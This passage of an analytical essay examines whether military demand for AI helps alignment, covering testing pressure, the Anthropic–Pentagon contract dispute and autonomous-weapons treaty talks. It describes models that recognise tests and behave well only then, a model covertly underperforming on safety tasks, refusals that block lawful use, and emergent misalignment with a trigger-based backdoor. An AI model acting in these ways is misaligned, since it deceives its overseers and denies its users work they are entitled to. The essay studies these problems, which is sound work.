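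A third programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception, studied how an enemy might fool an AI system, for instance with a printed pattern that makes a camera misidentify an object. Its researchers released their testing tools publicly, so civilian developers can use them. Language models have a similar weakness, in that users can word requests to get around their safeguards. But the programme did not address the main fear about misaligned AI, which is that it will deceive people.

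Military money has therefore helped research relevant to alignment, most clearly research into what happens inside a model. It is hard to say how much of this work would have happened anyway. Banks, hospitals and AI companies also want reliable systems, so a restriction on military AI would prevent only the work that nobody else would have funded.

### Three systems that are reliable or aligned, but not clearly both

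A reliable system does what its operators specify, with few failures, in the conditions they expect. Such a system is often aligned, but not always.

Suppose a commander orders an AI planning system to destroy a civilian town's only water supply, and it produces an excellent plan. The system is reliable and does what the commander wants. But if its developers meant it to refuse unlawful orders, it has failed to do what they intended.

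Suppose a commander gives a lawful order to destroy an ammunition store, and the system refuses. An old map may mark the building as a hospital, or the developers may have trained the system to be too cautious. The system may also be misaligned and have a goal that depends on keeping the store intact. The commander sees the same refusal in every case, and a tester would record a failure. An army would probably pay to get rid of such refusals, whatever their cause.

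In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, Aguirre describes the dilemma this creates. A weapon that can disobey its commander might become impossible to correct, but one that always obeys removes a barrier to atrocities that human soldiers now provide. It would help to let a system decline orders to attack but require it to always obey orders to stop or shut down. If it declined, officers who were sure of their order could attack by other means. Armed forces might still object, because an enemy who forged an order to stop could switch off a missile defence in the middle of an attack. They would need a secure way to verify who had sent the order.

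A system that passes every test because it recognises that it is being tested is the hardest case for the argument that military demand helps alignment. To its testers, it looks both reliable and aligned. Suppose it misbehaves in 1% of real operations. If it cannot distinguish tests from operations, testers who run 1,000 tests should see about ten failures and will almost certainly see at least one. But if it recognises 95% of the tests and behaves perfectly in those, the failure rate in testing falls to 0.05%, and the testers have a 61% chance of seeing no failures. If it recognises every test, running more tests will not reveal the problem.

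These rates are invented, but some real models do write that they suspect someone is testing them. This doesn't prove that a model is cheating, because it might have behaved the same way anyway, but it gives testers less reason to assume that good behaviour will continue outside the test.

Oversight after deployment matters more when models recognise tests. In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests leading models, describes monitoring models in use and investigating incidents, as well as auditing models beforehand. Armed forces could contribute to the audits too, because tests based on their detailed records of real operations might be much harder to recognise than scenarios written by researchers. A drone can't recognise a test, so an army that bought only drones would have little reason to develop such realistic tests.

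### Predictable to commanders, unpredictable to the enemy

Aguirre expects accidental battles to become more likely because an enemy can exploit predictable behaviour. For the same reason, letting a weapon improvise makes it more effective, but it also makes the weapon harder to test.

For example, an enemy will soon learn to shoot down a drone that always turns left when a missile approaches. If engineers let the drone choose at random among four manoeuvres at each of ten points, it has 4¹⁰ possible routes, or slightly more than a million, and the enemy can't predict which one it will take. Testers can't fly every route, but they can check that the drone never leaves its assigned area whichever one it takes, so the commander doesn't need to predict the route. Directive 3000.09 similarly requires attacks to stay within limits of place and time.

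The conflict is harder to avoid when the weapon also decides what to attack or whether to respond to warning shots, because engineers can't define limits on those decisions with a map. Aguirre expects the problem to grow as AI improves. Limits that hold whatever a system decides would be valuable for advanced AI, because people may be unable to predict its decisions. But unlike a drone, a misaligned advanced system might look for a way around its limits.

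### The pressure to field systems quickly

Armed forces also want new systems soon, and testing takes time. The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now also calls itself, wrote in its January 2026 AI strategy that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy does not define "alignment", which may mean the alignment of AI models or merely agreement among the Pentagon's offices. Secretary Pete Hegseth made the same comparison in a speech that month, straight after complaining about slow committees, as quoted in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). A later strategy for putting language models on warships and with Marine units repeats the trade-off, and The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* interprets it as referring to the AI systems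 themselves.

Hegseth listed testing and certification among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate, and created a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Directive 3000.09 is a departmental policy, so the board could perhaps waive its testing rules too. The Pentagon must be able to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. Managers of the leading projects must report how fast they deploy AI, and the Pentagon will judge AI projects mainly by how much people use them and how they affect missions. The strategy sets no comparable measure of how often the systems fail.

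The strategy calls for putting AI in operators' hands and collecting their feedback within days. There is a reasonable case for this speed, since soldiers will find faults that no tester thought of. Better testing need not be slow. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reports that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, made 13 recommendations for updating testing policy, partly so that troops would get weapons sooner. But operators can report only the faults they notice, and while they will notice a drone crashing in a sandstorm, they may not notice a planning model leaving out an option.

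Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that talk of an AI arms race is lowering safety standards that held during the nuclear arms race. Safety engineers traditionally start from a risk threshold, a level of danger above which somebody must act. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, and engineers could then try to show that a design stayed below it. Governments have not agreed on such a limit for AI. According to Khlaaf and West, AI companies and safety organisations instead use their own looser definitions of terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming", so a model can appear to meet defence standards without doing so.

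If Khlaaf and West are right, AI companies' weaker testing methods are spreading to the armed forces, instead of demanding military customers teaching the companies to test properly. They base this on an analysis of terms and institutions rather than a count of failures. They also regard existential risk from AI as speculative, though their point about thresholds doesn't depend on that. Their remedy, a return to established safety engineering, would probably improve most military software. It would be less effective for a system that recognises when it is being tested, because a threshold is useful only if engineers can estimate how often the system will fail in use.

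### Which pressure has prevailed

Pressure for speed has prevailed in the United States since 2025. In May 2025, Hegseth cut the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing to 46 people, about half its previous size. This office approves the test plans for major weapons and judges whether autonomous ones have met the directive's standards. In August, the deputy defence secretary placed the Pentagon's AI office under the head of research and engineering to drive adoption. The AI office had previously reported directly to the deputy secretary, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025).

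The division of the AI office that promotes responsible use was authorized to employ ten people but had only three in February 2026, and the GAO reported that the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the other posts. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has sought a far larger budget for its autonomous warfare office. By December, officials had set near-term deadlines for an Autonomous Warfare Command that Hegseth had proposed only two months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

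The Pentagon has also fallen behind its own plan. In 2022 it set itself 64 tasks for using AI responsibly, and aimed to finish 76% of them by the end of the 2025 fiscal year. By April 2026 it had finished 35, or 55%, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026). That figure does not measure whether any system became more trustworthy.

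The GAO also surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said that their project's requirements did not follow the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment, NPR reports. Those three answers are worrying if models can recognise tests, because monitoring may then be the only way to catch misbehaviour. But ten projects are a small sample, some were at an early stage, and most of the teams had at least begun to follow the principles. Six of the officials also said that their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations.

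Testing continues and still catches ordinary failures. Reuters reported that in a US Navy test off California in July 2025, one drone boat stalled and another ran into it and over its deck. Any navy will pay to fix a fault like that. Some senior officers also want more care, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026). Militaries do want reliable weapons, but the demand is strongest for fixing obvious failures, which provide little information about misalignment.

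### Testing requirements as an alternative to a ban

Testing requirements could preserve most of the benefit of military demand, with or without a narrow ban. Suppose armed forces paid for a tenth of all research on testing general-purpose models. If a ban on small anti-personnel drones cut that spending by a twentieth, the field would lose 0.5% of its funding. Armed forces would still need reliable software for logistics, intelligence and missile defence. A ban on all military AI would remove the whole tenth. The argument from military demand is therefore a fair objection to very broad restrictions but a weak one to a treaty on a single class of weapon.

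Current American requirements are not enough, because they cover weapons rather than general-purpose models and officials may be able to waive them. A statute would be harder to set aside, because the Barrier Removal Board can waive only non-statutory requirements. The Senate's draft defence act contains rules on autonomous weapons and military AI, but the House version is less detailed and the Senate's rules may be left out of the final act, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. To help with misalignment, a law would also have to require monitoring of general-purpose models after deployment and tests for deception.

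Testing can also do harm if it makes commanders trust a system too much, which is the risk compensation that Stafford and colleagues described. Suppose an army uses a model at ten headquarters and expects a dangerous failure at each of them once in 100 years, or one every ten years overall. Better testing halves the failure rate at each headquarters, so the army installs the model at 50. It should now expect a dangerous failure every four years. If the tests found only ordinary faults, misalignment will cause a larger share of the remaining failures, and the model will be in use at five times as many headquarters.

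## AI developers that refuse military uses

A company that builds advanced AI can decide which military work its models may do without a treaty or statute, and its decision covers the general-purpose models that most weapons rules leave out. A refusal could reduce the risk from misaligned AI in two ways. It might keep the most capable models out of settings where a failure is hard to stop, which would lower F and H. It might also keep the models themselves safer, which would lower D, if training a model to help kill people, or training it not to refuse, makes it behave worse in other work. The first effect depends on whether another supplier takes the work, and a dispute in 2026 was a good test of this.

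### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's Claude was the first leading AI model to run on the US government's classified networks, and the Pentagon began using it in 2024. By July 2025, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI were also Pentagon suppliers, according to Albon's *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (2025). Anthropic let the armed forces use Claude for intelligence analysis, planning and cyber operations, but its terms excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

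In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), a senior official explained why, saying that Anthropic's two exclusions had large grey areas, that the Pentagon could not negotiate each use with a supplier, and that Claude might block some uses unexpectedly. On February 24, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept the wording, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the later court opinion.

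Anthropic refused on February 26. Amodei did not oppose autonomous weapons in principle and wrote that they might be critical to national defence. But he argued that today's leading models were "simply not reliable enough" to run them and lacked the judgement of professional troops. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not caught up with AI, which could combine records the government is already allowed to buy without a warrant into a complete picture of anyone's life. He did not mention misalignment.

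Hegseth announced the next day that Anthropic was a supply chain risk, a label normally reserved for companies tied to foreign adversaries. He formally made the determination on March 3, and on March 6 the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Because Hegseth had used two different laws, Anthropic sued in two courts. A judge in San Francisco blocked the government from acting on the determination while the case continued, but the appeals court in Washington declined to do the same in April.

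On August 27 Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in the San Francisco case. She found that its products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). She also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and Hegseth's order barring military contractors from any business with the company. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute objected that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty an army faces when a supplier reserves control over lawful uses (Thayer 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). The other designation still stood, so the Pentagon continued to treat Anthropic as a risk.

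The appeals court upheld that second designation on September 25 by two votes to one, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. The majority noted that restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. Anthropic and the Pentagon had also disagreed about whether the contract barred Claude from a military operation already under way overseas. The majority worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority rejected the retaliation claim because it thought the Pentagon had acted over a contract term, not the company's opinions.

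Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former officials, including two former national security advisers, supported the request. They called the designation a pretext because the Pentagon had announced it on social media before preparing any formal justification (Vincent 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree.

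Both sides argue from the unpredictability of language models. Anthropic cites it as a reason to keep a person in charge of each attack, while the Pentagon and the appeals court see a reason not to depend on a model whose maker has given it grounds to refuse. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that at a hearing in May, two of the judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the supplier might be enough to justify the designation. Both concerns are reasonable, but the rulings settle only who may choose a military supplier and leave open whether a language model is safe to put in charge of a weapon.

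### Who took over the work, and on what terms

OpenAI reached an agreement for classified work on February 27, the day Anthropic's deadline expired. On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, the startup Reflection, and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that relying on a single partner had been irresponsible, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

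The companies accepted some version of "all lawful use", but the agreements differ. OpenAI has published parts of its contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). Google has not, so its terms are known from press reports, including Axios's *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) and an article by Tom's Hardware.

| Supplier | Limit on autonomous weapons | Control over safety settings |
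|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, until its exclusion | No use in fully autonomous weapons | Anthropic built restrictions into the model |
| OpenAI | No independent direction of such weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | OpenAI keeps full discretion |
| Google | Should not be used "without appropriate human oversight and control", but Google has no veto over lawful operations | Google changes settings and filters at the government's request |
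| The other companies | Not public | Not public |

OpenAI's limit is weaker than it looks, because it applies only where some other rule already requires human control. Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, pointed out in a letter to Hegseth that no American law prohibits autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 also does not require a person to approve each attack. OpenAI says the contract locks in today's rules, so a later change to the directive would not loosen them. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, concluded from the published wording and American contract law that this appears to be wrong. The question gained practical importance in June, when the White House ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive.

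The technical limits in the agreement may matter more than the legal ones. OpenAI supplies its models only through the cloud, so the Pentagon cannot install them on a drone, which OpenAI argues would be necessary for a fully autonomous weapon. A drone that has lost its radio link could not use a model in a distant data centre. But the model could still choose an area and describe the targets before launch, and a simpler program on the drone could carry out the attack. OpenAI would then have to rely on its filters and its staff with security clearances to detect what the orders were for.

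In a July letter, Warren asked Hegseth for the full text of all eight agreements, and whether the Pentagon had offered any of the companies terms it had refused Anthropic. At that point, the Pentagon had given Congress no details beyond the "lawful operational use" standard, so outsiders could not tell how far the competitors' contracts included the terms Anthropic wanted.

### Whether the refusal changed what the military does

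Anthropic had never agreed to the two uses it refused, and Amodei wrote that, to the company's knowledge, the exclusions had not slowed military adoption. The refusal therefore did not end any existing military use of Claude. The Pentagon responded by removing Claude from all its other work, including work that Anthropic was willing to do.

Some of that work was already close to lethal force. Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that analyses classified data and proposes and ranks targets. It supported American operations against Iran after the ban, according to McNamee, who relays reporting by the *Washington Post*. A person still made the formal decision, so this was decision support and did not break Anthropic's terms. But a company that refuses only fully autonomous weapons does not prevent the harm a misaligned model could do by ranking targets. That harm could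 be great, because the people who approve the model's proposals may have little other information.

Replacing Claude took about half a year. In March, a Pentagon official expected the change to take more than a month even to begin (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). On September 10, eight days after the 180 days ran out, Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers and that Maven had switched months earlier (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). Maven's users now had ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. The armed forces had no gap in service because they kept using Claude until a replacement was ready, and Anthropic offered to supply Claude at nominal cost until then.

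This is almost entirely displacement. Michael also said that Maven's users preferred ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than both. He is a party to the dispute, so his praise for the replacements is weak evidence of their quality. An anonymous official told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home took four hours on government systems. But the official was describing an unclassified portal that could not run agents or read email, so the comparison is of little use in judging the models.

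The case for refusal is harder to make when the military can use another model instead. If the replacement is 25% more likely to cause a disaster than the original, refusing lowers the risk only when the chance of replacement is below 1 ÷ 1.25, or 80%. If the two are equally dangerous, refusing lowers the risk unless replacement is certain, but only slightly if it is nearly certain. Three rivals already held Pentagon contracts in 2025, so the chance of replacement in this case was close to 100%. Nobody has published a comparison of how Claude, ChatGPT and Grok fail in military work, so it isn't clear whether the change made a disaster more or less likely.

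Breaking Defense reported in May that the National Security Agency was apparently using Anthropic's unreleased Mythos model despite the ban, because of its abilities in cyber warfare. This exception suggests that a refusal would have more force when the supplier's model has no equal, because the supplier then has some bargaining power, at least until a competitor catches up.

The Pentagon also found another supplier after an earlier refusal. In 2018 Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone video, after thousands of its employees protested. Palantir took on much of the work, so the Pentagon kept the capability. Claude later became part of the targeting process through Palantir's Maven system. By April 2026 Google had agreed to "all lawful use" of its AI on classified networks.

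The dispute changed how many companies the Pentagon depends on. Suppose each model has an independent 5% chance of being dangerously misaligned. With one supplier, the chance that the Pentagon is using such a model is 5%. With three, the chance that it is using at least one rises to 14%, but the chance that all three are misaligned is about one in 8,000. Adding suppliers therefore reduces the danger if staff use the models to check one another, but increases it if each model does its own job unchecked. Michael described the models as suited to different missions, which sounds more like separate jobs than cross-checking. The models may also share flaws, since their makers use similar data and methods. As Scientific American noted, every model also fails in its own way, so staff must learn how each one behaves from scratch.

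Refusals would work better if all the leading companies refused the same thing. Google and OpenAI both say they share Anthropic's two red lines, and if their contracts had enforced those lines, the Pentagon would have had far fewer suppliers to choose from. It would still have had open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Michael has described open-source suppliers as a new effort for the Pentagon. An army that runs such a model on its own computers can remove any restriction, and no company sees what it does with the model afterwards. A refusal that pushed military work toward open-weight models could raise F, since the people best able to recognise a dangerous change in the model would no longer be monitoring it.

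### What military training might do to a model

A company that refuses military uses might avoid having to alter its own models, even if the refusal changes nothing for the armed forces. This depends on how the company had restricted those uses. A contract clause or a filter, which is separate software that blocks certain requests or answers, can be removed without changing the model. A trained refusal is part of the model's weights, so removing it means altering the model, which may affect its other behaviour.

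AI companies adapt models for national security customers. Anthropic supplied them with custom models, and Vincent describes the models on the Pentagon's internal portal as tuned for government. OpenAI wrote that competitors had reduced or removed safeguards for such customers, and that it would not supply models without safety training. None of the companies has published exactly what the tuning involves.

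The main reason to worry is a result called emergent misalignment, in which training a model to do one bad thing makes it behave badly in general. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues described it in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They further trained GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. Then they asked the model about other things, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, including some that recommended that AI enslave humanity. The original model gave no misaligned answers to those eight questions. On a broader set of questions, about 6% of the further-trained model's answers were misaligned.

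Three further experiments in that paper bear on military use:

- Betley and colleagues kept the same flawed code but changed the requests, so that users asked for it to teach a class on computer security. The misalignment disappeared.
- They trained another model to comply with harmful requests. It complied far more often than the model trained on flawed code, but it rarely gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions.
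- They trained a model to write flawed code only when a particular marker appeared in the request. Without the marker, fewer than 0.1% of its answers to the selected questions were misaligned. With it, about half were.

The team published a longer version in *Nature* in January 2026. The effect persisted in GPT-4.1, a newer and more capable model, at a rate of about 50%.

Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues investigated why the bad behaviour spreads in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026). They trained models to give bad medical advice, and the models became misaligned on other subjects too. The researchers then added a penalty for any change in how a model answered questions outside medicine. Models trained with the penalty still learned to give bad medical advice but otherwise behaved normally. A model can therefore learn a narrow fault, but ordinary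 training tends to produce a general one, which fits the training examples more efficiently and is more stable once learned. As a precaution, developers tuning models for military use could penalise changes outside the military task and check that the penalty worked.

Training a model for lethal work might not have the same effect as training it on flawed code. In the original experiment, the assistant secretly harms the person it is supposed to help. A targeting model does what its user openly asks, for a purpose the user considers legitimate, which is closer to the case where the user requests flawed code for a security class. Removing refusals resembles the experiment in which a model was trained to comply with harmful requests and became easier to misuse but mostly not misaligned. However, language models learn from human writing, in which people who help to kill are often villains. Training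 that rewards such help might push a model towards that character, especially if some examples involve killing civilians or deceiving superiors.

No one appears to have published a test of whether training on military data makes a model misaligned in other work. The closest study is probably *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026), by Jack FitzGerald and colleagues at EdgeRunner AI, a company that builds models for armed forces. They altered a military model to suppress its refusals. The share of questions it answered rose by 66.5 percentage points, and its performance on other military tasks fell by about 2% on average. These figures measure the model's usefulness to soldiers, not whether it would lie to its operators or give a civilian dangerous advice.

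Researchers could cheaply test whether training a model on lethal tasks corrupts it, since Betley and colleagues needed only 6,000 examples. They could train copies of one model on targeting exercises, some with a stated lawful purpose and some without, and train another copy on the same amount of supply planning. They could then question all the copies about unrelated matters. The exercises could come from published military history, so the work would not have to be secret. Until someone runs such an experiment, the claim that this training corrupts a model is a plausible guess from other kinds of data.

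### Models that object without saying so

Leaving a model's objections in place also has dangers. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that one of its leading models did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks, and OpenAI's monitoring mostly missed it. OpenAI thought an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of those tasks.

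The tasks were not military, so the finding does not show that a model would do the same with a target list. But many people have moral doubts about killing, and a model that has learned from their writing and from safety training might well treat choosing targets as objectionable. A planning model might then leave out the best option or report that it found no suitable target, and the commander would see a poor plan without any sign that the model had refused.

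This suggests that the appeals court's concern is too narrow. If a model shuts down in the middle of an operation, everyone notices, and staff can switch to another method. Covert underperformance can continue for months, and it is misalignment by any definition, whatever the model's moral reasons. An army would have reason to distrust such a model even if it agreed with the model's conclusion in a particular case, because it could no longer trust the model's reports of its own work.

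It is probably safest for a model's training to match the contract governing its use. If a company has trained a model to object to autonomous attacks, a contract that rules them out also prevents a conflict between the model's training and its orders. If the contract allows them, the model may refuse, comply or secretly do the job badly, and the developer cannot be sure in advance which. Retraining the model would remove the conflict but might cause the side effects that Betley and colleagues found. Whichever option a company chooses, it should train the model to make any refusal openly, and test whether it does.

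### Influence from inside and the signal of refusing

OpenAI defends accepting military work partly on the grounds that it can monitor how its models are used. Under its agreement, security-cleared engineers work alongside military users, safety and alignment researchers are also involved, and the company runs and updates its own filters. It can end the contract if the government breaks the terms. These arrangements could lower F, because OpenAI would learn of failures on classified networks and could correct the next version. Anthropic has largely lost the ability to observe its own models on those networks.

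How much influence a supplier keeps depends on what it can enforce. Concrete powers, such as reading the records of a model's use or switching it off, are worth the most, and OpenAI appears to have more of them than Google. Google's staff may also see problems, but the company cannot veto a lawful use and must help to change its filters when the government asks. Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who spent two months trying to prevent Google's deal, said that it relied on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". Anthropic's experience before the break is also discouraging. It was the best-established supplier on classified networks, but the Pentagon did not take up its offer of joint research on reliability.

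A refusal can affect people other than the buyer. Anthropic's refusal led to a public argument about contract terms that would not have happened if the company had quietly signed. Within days of the break, OpenAI and the Pentagon added wording to their agreement that rules out domestic surveillance of Americans, including through purchased data, which was one of Anthropic's specific complaints. Public criticism of OpenAI may have contributed to this as much as Anthropic's example did. The dispute also drew attention in Congress. A lobbyist for the Future of Life Institute told Axios in April that more congressional offices were getting in touch, though Axios judged that legislation was still far off.

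But other companies also saw that the refusal was expensive. Anthropic says the designation has lost it billions of dollars in business. In its petition for a rehearing, it argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). If the ruling stands, a company that objects to one use will risk exclusion from all military work. In the race models, that would be a poor outcome if the companies most willing to refuse are also the most careful, since they would lose money and position to less careful rivals. But those companies may not be the most careful, because a company's views on surveillance and weapons don't show how well it tests its models.

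The ruling leaves room for developers to refuse military work more quietly. In February, after an internal ethics review, Google withdrew from a Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones. Two months later, it signed its agreement for classified work. Officials have less reason to call declining to compete a threat to operations, because it does not restrict anything the Pentagon has already bought, but it also leaves the project to the other entrants.

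## Weapons treaties as practice for agreements on advanced AI

A company that turns down military work cannot stop a competitor from taking it, and a government that gives up a weapon on its own cannot stop its rivals from building it. A treaty can bind all of them. Countries may one day need a treaty on advanced AI, and some campaigners think negotiating limits on autonomous weapons would be good practice. If they are right, a weapons treaty could lower D, the probability that somebody builds a dangerously misaligned system, even if it did nothing to keep weapons away from such a system.

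### Why autonomous weapons might be a good rehearsal

Aguirre makes the fullest case for this in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, which lists seven ways in which autonomous weapons resemble AGI:

- Competitors are likely to race for both, and the race is dangerous.
- Armed forces will certainly have a part in autonomous weapons and may have one in AGI.
- National governments will certainly have a part in autonomous weapons and probably in AGI.
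- Developers are likely to keep secrets, and some of the knowledge is dangerous to share.
- It is hard to say who is responsible for what the system does.
- People may be unable to predict or control the system.
- Early versions are dangerous because they work badly, and later ones because they work well.

Aguirre doubts that the methods and institutions for governing AGI will appear quickly when governments need them. Bodies that already work on AI, such as the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, leave out military questions because that makes agreement easier. But military rivalry would be central to the most dangerous kind of race to AGI. Aguirre therefore wants governments to practise on a military subject, and calls autonomous weapons the "easiest possible opportunity" for military powers to agree on something. In 2020 few companies made money from the weapons that a treaty might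 ban, and most AI researchers opposed an arms race in them. In one survey, 61% of people opposed the use of these weapons and 22% supported it, although the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had commissioned the survey.

The argument combines three claims. Negotiating a weapons treaty would give governments skills and institutions they lack. A treaty would also set a precedent, because rival powers would have agreed that machines must not make certain decisions. Both the skills and the precedent would carry over to advanced AI, even though it is a different technology with different developers.

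### Doubts about the rehearsal

Bogosian, replying to Aguirre, doubted that governments had learned much that would help with AGI from the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. The comparison is closer than it sounds, since a landmine also attacks without a human decision. Aguirre answered that the Biological Weapons Convention was a better comparison and that governments had learned something from it about managing dangerous technology, but did not say what.

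Bogosian also expected agreement to be easier on civilian subjects such as supercomputing or internet connectivity. Aguirre replied that hardly anyone cares about an international agreement on connectivity, so reaching one would prove little. A useful test therefore needs a weapon that armed forces value, but not so much that they refuse to give it up. Bogosian predicted that AI weapons would become harder to agree on as they became more useful in battle, and that has happened. Drones have become central to the war in Ukraine, and the money the Pentagon has requested for autonomous warfare gives many companies a reason to oppose a ban.

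A ban might also be the wrong kind of practice if the aim is for developers to build AGI responsibly, as Bogosian hoped, rather than for governments to forbid it. Bogosian thought armies could learn about responsible development by building autonomous weapons with care. Aguirre replied that hardly anyone wanted to ban every kind of autonomous weapon, so armies could still practise on defensive and non-lethal systems. That reply is fair, especially since a narrow ban would have little effect on military spending for testing.

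Other critics doubt that a workable rule exists. Human approval, for instance, achieves little if officers press "confirm" every time. A treaty between governments that distrust each other also needs a simple rule, and it is hard to draw a simple line between autonomous and piloted drones. Aguirre replied that experts who met to discuss the problem had come up with good ideas, and that armed forces will have some policy on these weapons whether or not outsiders help write it. The critics wanted to see a workable proposal before the campaign, which seems reasonable. Aguirre's proposal to start with small anti-personnel drones partly meets their objection, but the same small drone can be piloted or autonomous depending on its software, so a treaty would have to ban both kinds or find a way to inspect the software.

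Aguirre also wrote that avoiding an arms race in weapons would help rivals recognise that coordination is better for each of them. A commenter objected that rivals often know this already and race anyway, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Each cell in the table below shows country A's yearly gain, followed by country B's.

| | B holds back | B builds the weapon |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
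| A builds the weapon | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Countries A and B both do better if both hold back than if both build. But each gets one more point by building, whatever the other does, even if both know they would gain from mutual restraint. Aguirre admitted that the original wording was unclear and did not dispute this point.

The risk of getting caught can remove the incentive to cheat on a treaty if the countries face the same choice every year. Suppose country A cheats, and country B builds the weapon too as soon as it finds out. A gains one extra point for each year of undetected cheating, and afterwards gets two points a year less than if the treaty had survived. If B finds out after one year, A's whole gain is gone six months later, but if B takes ten years, the gain takes another five to disappear. A weapons treaty would therefore be much better practice for agreements on advanced AI if rivals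 learned from it how to catch each other quickly.

### Thirteen years of talks in Geneva

Most of the negotiating has taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members can add protocols on particular weapons. They agreed in November 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons and began with informal meetings in 2014. A formal group of government experts first met in 2017. In 2019 the members endorsed 11 guiding principles, including that people remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. At their 2021 review conference, they could not agree to negotiate a treaty.

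The 128 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Their most recent protocol, from 2003, deals with explosives left behind after a war. Their last new protocol to ban a weapon was the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers.

No country can veto a UN General Assembly resolution, but the resolutions are not binding. In November 2023, the Assembly's disarmament committee passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons with 164 votes in favour (Stop Killer Robots, *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*). The five votes against came from Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia, and China abstained (*First Committee Report 2023*). A 2024 resolution set up talks in New York that were open to every country (Stop Killer Robots, *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*). In 2025,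 support in the committee fell to 156 votes.

On October 29, 2026, 163 countries voted for a resolution calling on members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to move on to negotiations on AI weapons. Nine abstained. The United States, which had not been among the opponents in 2023, voted against the resolution, along with Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026). The United States and Russia preferred open-ended discussions and voluntary guidelines.

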